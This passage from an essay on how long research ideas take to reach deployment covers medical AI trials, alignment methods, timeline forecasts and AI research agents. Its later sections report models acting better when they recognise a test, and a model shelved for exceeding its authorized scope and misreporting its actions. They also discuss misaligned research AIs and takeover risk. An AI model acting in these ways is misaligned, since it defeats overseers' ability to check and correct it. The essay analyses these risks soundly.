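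Part of the earlier delay was technical. The developers of IDx-DR already had a program that looked for signs of the disease without deep learning, but it would have sent too many healthy people to specialists. In October 2016 Abràmoff, Lou and colleagues reported in *Improved Automated Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy on a Publicly Available Dataset Through Integration of Deep Learning* that adding convolutional networks raised the share of healthy people the system correctly cleared from about 59 to 87 percent, with no significant change in the share of sick people it detected. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 have the disease, this would cut the number of healthy people sent to a specialist from about 370 to 117.

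Medical data was also harder to get. Most people can label a photograph of a sunset, but judging damage to a retina takes training. In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Retinal Fundus Photographs* (2016), Gulshan, Peng and colleagues described Google's own eye-screening network, which used 128,175 images. Fifty-four ophthalmologists and senior trainees graded the images, with three to seven opinions on each. Google had turned a contest winner into photo search in seven months, but it took about four years to publish this network, and publication was still well short of use in clinics.

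Technical delay and regulatory delay can't be fully separated. A developer who expects to need a trial may design the product more slowly, and investors may hesitate to fund it. The 15 months include only the time that trials and approval took directly, so their full effect could have been larger.

The trial also gave the developers information that they could not have got from stored images. It enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, where the staff who took the photographs were not eye specialists. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that the system detected 87 percent of the people with more than mild retinopathy, where it had to exceed 85 percent, and correctly cleared 91 percent of the others, where it had to exceed 82.5 percent. Missing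 about one case in eight matters more here than in a search for holiday pictures, because a patient whom the system wrongly clears may lose the chance of early treatment.

Google's eye-screening system did well in tests but later ran into problems in clinics. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes its use in Thailand. The system rejected 21 percent of 1,838 images as too low in quality, often because nurses had taken them in poorly lit rooms. Solving such problems takes time whether or not a regulator requires it.

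Regulators can also let a product into use and collect much of the evidence afterwards. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes the conditions. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications.

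This arrangement shortens the time to first deployment by moving part of the testing into ordinary use. It suits acne creams better than riskier drugs, because testing on a few hundred patients can miss rare harms. If the system seriously harmed 0.6 percent of patients, there would be about a 5 percent chance that none of the first 500 would be seriously harmed.

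## What the lags imply for alignment methods

The lags give reason to hope that some alignment research begun now can still affect the powerful AI systems of the next few years. The argument is that alignment is a kind of computing research, and computing research reaches products quickly. Both premises, like the conclusion, are true of some alignment research and false or doubtful for the rest.

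The first step holds for most methods already in use. Constitutional AI, DPO and activation probes are all machine learning methods that researchers can test on existing models. The step is weaker for foundational alignment research, which is theoretical and doesn't yet yield methods to run on current models. Agent foundations, for example, is the study of what it means for any system to have goals and beliefs, and decision theory is the study of how such a system should choose. Both are closer to mathematics and philosophy than to software development, and Ahmadpoor and Jones found that mathematics was the field most remote from patents.

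The second step holds only once an idea has a working form, and some ideas took more than a decade to reach that point. From then, the median wait for deployment was two years. The conclusion also depends on when AI that people can't control arrives. A two-year lag is short if that is ten years away, but too long if it is one year away.

### Products or protections

The right precedent for an alignment method's lag depends on what the method does for the company that adopts it. RLHF and DPO made models more useful, so developers had the same reason to adopt them as to adopt the transformer. A method that only prevents harm is more like differential privacy or program verification, which had very different lags from each other.

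A safeguard that needs extra resources can still be deployed quickly. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers needed more computing, which the company could buy, and they reached a product within four months. Program proofs needed scarce experts and often a redesign of the software, neither of which a company could buy quickly. This comparison covers very few cases, but it suggests that developers adopt a safeguard sooner if they can add it to a finished product.

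Customers may not reward the safer product. Cardano, a blockchain designed with formal verification in mind, has not displaced Ethereum, even though hackers have stolen hundreds of millions of dollars through security failures on Ethereum. Ethereum came first, which may be enough to explain this. A safeguard that arrives late can face the same problem if people already depend on a system without it.

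| Present state of the alignment idea | Closest past cases | Their waits |
|---|---|---|
| Works on current models and makes them more useful | DPO, RLHF, the transformer | 6 months to 2 years from working form to product |
| Works, but costs money, accuracy or labor | Constitutional classifiers, differential privacy, program proofs | Less than 4 months to 29 years from first statement to use |
| Has no working form | Diffusion models, backpropagation, LSTM, mixture-of-experts | 5 to 26 years from first statement to working form |

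The last row includes only ideas that eventually worked, so it is too optimistic for an idea that may never work.

When an alignment idea is still a theory, quick adoption at the end makes little difference. Suppose a theory has a 20 percent chance of yielding a working method within eight years, and a working method has a 90 percent chance of reaching a product within two more years. The chance of both is 18 percent. Making adoption certain would raise it only to 20 percent, while doubling the chance of a working method would raise it to 36 percent. The decision to fund the theory therefore depends mostly on its chance of yielding a working method, and the short lags of recent alignment methods are not evidence about that chance.

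### Do new fields need 30 years to mature?

Some people who follow alignment research expect a much longer wait, because they think a new and intellectually demanding field takes 30 to 40 years to mature. In their view, the founders' ideas are so striking that most young researchers spend years adding detail to them. Serious criticism comes only from a younger generation, 20 or 30 years later, and rival schools find common ground after that. If alignment research is 10 to 15 years old, it has another 15 to 30 years to go. More money would not help much, because the delay comes from how people adopt and abandon ideas.

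The figure of 30 to 40 years is an impression of how academic fields develop rather than a measurement. "Maturity" is also harder to date than the arrival of a working form. But the pattern is plausible, and it resembles the early rejection of backpropagation.

An immature field can still produce useful methods. RLHF reached the public while alignment research was still young. In other fields, practice has often come long before theory. People gambled for thousands of years before anyone worked out the theory of probability, and central banks are centuries older than macroeconomics. Sometimes theory comes first. Gödel, Church and Turing worked out the limits of computation in the 1930s, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer.

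Gamblers and central bankers could learn from their mistakes, though. Many people who work on the foundations of alignment do so because they fear that developers would not get a second attempt with a sufficiently capable AI. Alignment can probably advance through practice, as other fields did, if dangerous failures appear first in weaker systems, where developers can study and fix them. An immature theory is a much bigger problem if developers cannot recover from the first serious failure.

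The lack of feedback also makes foundational work hard to manage. A researcher can spend years on a problem without a publishable result, and a funder can't easily distinguish slow progress from none. Einstein took about ten years to develop one of his main ideas from a first hint into a finished theory, but most people who work that long without results will not produce anything comparable.

### Handing unfinished theory to AI

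Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that a theory can matter even if people never finish it. Once AI systems can do research, people can direct them better along a line of research that is already well understood, so even a very incomplete theory could serve as a prompt. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to pursue.

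Nesov is mainly thinking of agent foundations and decision theory, which people might need decades to make practical without AI help. The argument matters less for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, or for AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing harm even if it tries to. Both may be useful soon without handing the research over to AIs.

If Nesov is right, the lag that matters for theory is the time researchers need to make the problem clear enough, rather than the time they would need to finish the theory themselves. They would only have to do this before capable AI arrives, and AI would then do most of the work of developing the theory into a usable form.

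Commenters on the essay raised several objections. One pointed out that an hour spent on theory can't be spent on testing current models or on policy. This commenter agreed that a half-finished paper on decision theory was probably better than nothing, but guessed that short timelines make long-horizon research a tenth as useful. Even if that guess is right, research that would have been 20 times as valuable as the alternative would still be twice as valuable.

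The same commenter warned that a flawed theory could steer AI researchers toward bad ideas, and suspected that theorists like the argument because it justifies what they already do. The suspicion is fair and is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't imply that the argument is false.

A more serious objection is that the AI doing the research might be misaligned. Nesov's plan requires a period in which AI is good enough to extend a theory and people can still either trust it or check its work. Another commenter concluded that people should concentrate on finding ways to verify a line of research, so that they can safely hand it to AI, and on finding out whether it is workable at all. This seems the best use of Nesov's idea, because a half-finished theory with a clear test of success is much safer to delegate than one that only its inventor can judge.

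Preparing research for AI to finish also differs from preparing it for people to finish. One commenter on Nesov's essay pointed out that AIs doing research at a company will work on a theory only if the company's leaders choose it or let the AIs choose. Theorists would then need to convince those leaders that their work is credible, and perhaps put themselves in a position to supervise AI agents.

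Another commenter replied that outsiders could do the research themselves, because AI companies sell access to models nearly as good as their best. Others doubted that this would last, since companies might keep most of their computing for their own research or stop selling their strongest models because of the risk of misuse. If progress sped up enough, a 90-day delay in public access could leave outsiders with far less capable models than the companies had.

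Recent events give the doubters some support. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, used internal Claude models when he proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Someone outside the company with an equally good idea could not have used those models.

### Which work can wait

The commenter who wrote about company leaders also suggested delaying projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering much faster. Suppose AI halves coding time every year. A project that would take 12 months of coding today would take three months if it started two years from now.

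Waiting would save nine months of labor, but the result would arrive after 27 months instead of 12. The argument for delay therefore rests on saving researchers' time, and it fails if the result is needed soon. It is strongest for studies that will go out of date anyway, such as an experiment on how current models resist a particular attack. Faster coding doesn't make people change their minds sooner, so the argument is weakest for work that has to spread from person to person, such as introducing a research agenda or informing a policy debate.

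Together with Nesov's argument, this suggests doing conceptual work now and leaving much of the programming to AI. But if AI soon becomes as good at conceptual work as at programming, the case for waiting applies to both.

The value of a late result depends on when powerful AI arrives. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) compares scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimates each scenario's "leverage," meaning how much good a person could do if that scenario came true, regardless of how likely it is.

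Forethought thinks leverage over preventing an AI takeover is probably highest if automation comes in two to ten years. People who can start work immediately have the most influence at the short end of that range, while funders have more at the long end, because it is hard to spend large sums well quickly. Leverage over improving the future in other ways is probably highest if automation is more than ten years away.

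Part of the reasoning is that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. Two of the researchers each estimated the chance of a very good future without a takeover, by multiplying the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, putting people with good enough values in charge, and avoiding later failures of judgment or bargaining. For automation by 2027, one researcher's figures give

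0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 = 0.21.

The same researcher's result for 2035 is 0.27, about 29 percent higher than for 2027. The other researcher's results are 0.044 for 2027 and 0.068 for 2035, an increase of about 54 percent. By these estimates, reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

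The numbers are very rough. The two researchers differ by a factor of four or more on how likely a very good future is, and they say that making the estimates on a different day could have reversed the ranking. The timing of the scenarios is more useful for foundational research. A method that takes ten years to develop can't reduce risk in the 2027 scenario unless AI finishes it sooner. In the 2045 scenario, people might finish it themselves, and Forethought notes that starting such work now is often useful because delaying some of it has drawbacks.

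### Faster mathematics

AI may already be shortening the theoretical stage. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI, or people with heavy AI assistance, solved dozens of open mathematical problems in a few months, including the Riemann hypothesis.

OpenAI released 372 results in a single day in October 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model had worked on about 4,000 problems. It fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 percent. Each result took the equivalent of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, which the paper very roughly prices at $100 to $1,000.

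At that price, an alignment theorist with a precisely stated conjecture should try the model on it. It got a result on only about 9 percent of the problems, but a failed attempt costs little compared with a year of a researcher's time.

However, alignment theory has few problems in that form. Mathematicians had already stated the 4,000 problems, and the Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859. Much of the difficulty in agent foundations is finding the right definitions. For example, before anyone can try to prove that a system will keep its intended goals as it learns, someone has to define "goal" in a way that applies to a neural network. As with program verification, a proof based on a poor definition would be of little use.

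Mathematical results are also unusually easy to correct and keep. Leech and colleagues found that 42 percent of OpenAI's results came with a complete computer-checked proof. Within days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. As djbinder notes, a theorem stays proved. Researchers have to keep testing an alignment method, however, because one that works on one model can fail on the next.

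Theorems also need further work before they become products. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results and did not expect anyone to deploy its faster Fourier transform soon. But he was confident that if mathematicians came to understand the ideas in all 372 papers, they would find new uses for them, some practical. If AI produces alignment theory equally fast, people will still need to understand it well enough to know when to rely on it.

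### Research without a score

Most research doesn't begin with a precise problem and end with a proof. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could do this more open-ended kind of research. They gave an agent the central questions from two unpublished machine learning papers, along with six days, $3,000 for running the language model, and extra computing for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

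The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like those of the original authors, then abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach. Both finished with more than half of their language model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticized the papers, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the research.

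A test with a second model and different software had similar results. Still, two research questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Developers have since released stronger models, so the result may not be a lasting limit.

The agents' failure to change course also affects the argument about maturing fields. If AI researchers could drop bad ideas more easily than people do, they might get through a generation's worth of criticism in months, but these agents were worse at dropping bad ideas than the human authors were.

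Agents do better on research that a computer can score. Kirgis and colleagues list an earlier experiment in which agents improved methods for training a stronger model under a weaker model's supervision, and did better than a limited human comparison. This is a real alignment problem, because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. AI can therefore already shorten some alignment research, mainly where researchers have a good way to measure success.

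### One year left, or many

Two forecasts published on 10 November 2026 have very different implications for slow research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

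Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. They calculate that AI accounts for a 1.7-fold speedup. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4 percent. METR's range for the total speedup was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warned of possible errors. Their simpler methods, which extend recent trends, mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

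If alignment research sped up by the same factor, ten years of work would take just under six. That would not necessarily help, because the systems that need aligning would also arrive sooner. If a safety method is ten years away and the system that needs it is eight years away, doubling the speed of both brings them to five and four years, and the method is still late. One commenter on Nesov's essay made the same point. AI helps only if it speeds up alignment more than the rest of AI development, and the opposite seems more likely for foundational work, because so much of AI development has a measurable score to improve.

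Lifland and colleagues say companies are not on track to align an AI that can replace their researchers, and call for a pause or a much slower pace. A slowdown would give every unfinished method more time, including those that AI can't yet help with.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organizations will set the pace of its effects on society. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials would still take years. They go on to ask how trials could become faster without losing their purpose. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Part of their evidence is the study with the rejected research papers, which is not independent support because Kapoor and Narayanan also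 worked on it.

Slow institutions would give researchers more time if the main dangers come from AI's spread through society, but much less if the danger begins inside an AI company, where a system that can do research doesn't need a hospital or regulator to adopt it. Kapoor and colleagues also regard alignment as only one of several defenses and consider society's resilience the most neglected. Resilience could reduce the harm if alignment methods arrive late, but building it depends on the same slow institutions.

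### Knowing whether a method works

Google and Baidu could tell fairly quickly whether neural translation was better than older methods, because they had test sentences and human raters, and someone who knows both languages can usually recognize a bad translation. Alignment researchers have no equally good test, partly because the failures that matter most may be very rare.

Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one of every 10,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of finding nothing. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 tasks in a row without a failure, and those tasks would have to resemble real use. At a rate of one in 10,000, a model given a million tasks a day would fail about 100 times a day.

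A model may also behave better on an alignment test because it recognizes the test, as in the experiments on deliberative alignment. Adding more tests of the same kind can't correct for this if the model recognizes them all. Translation systems did not have this problem, and testing them on more sentences could make their scores more precise.

This difficulty can delay a good method, because its inventors can't prove that it works. It can also let a poor method into products too early, which would look like a short lag in the tables but would not make anyone safer.

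### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Imperfect tests can still change what a company does. OpenAI had planned to release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model was meant to power ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming tool, Codex. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorized scope and one of how it reported its actions. A model that exceeds its task and misreports what it did is dangerous because it is hard to catch.

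OpenAI could make this decision without knowing the exact rate of harm in ordinary use, because the new model was worse than an earlier one. Comparing models is a practical way to avoid some of the difficulty of testing, but it can't detect a fault that both models share or one that is better hidden in the new model.

The decision also changes the commercial value of alignment methods. If a company can't sell a model until it passes such tests, a method that helps the model pass is worth as much to the company as one that makes it more capable. Methods that once looked like costly protections could then spread as quickly as product improvements. But developers may adopt whatever raises the test score, including methods that only teach a model to look honest.

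The incentive lasts only as long as the company keeps its standard. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for scrapping the model but argues that a private company should not be the one to make that decision. OpenAI built the model, judged whether it was safe enough and would have earned the money from selling it. A competitor with the same results could have released its model.

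Because so few companies develop the most capable models, a researcher who convinces one of them can see a method in use within months. That is a success for a method that improves a product, even if no other company adopts it. But the lag for a method meant to prevent a catastrophe may be better measured to the date when the last developer of such models adopts it, because one developer that leaves it out could still cause the catastrophe.
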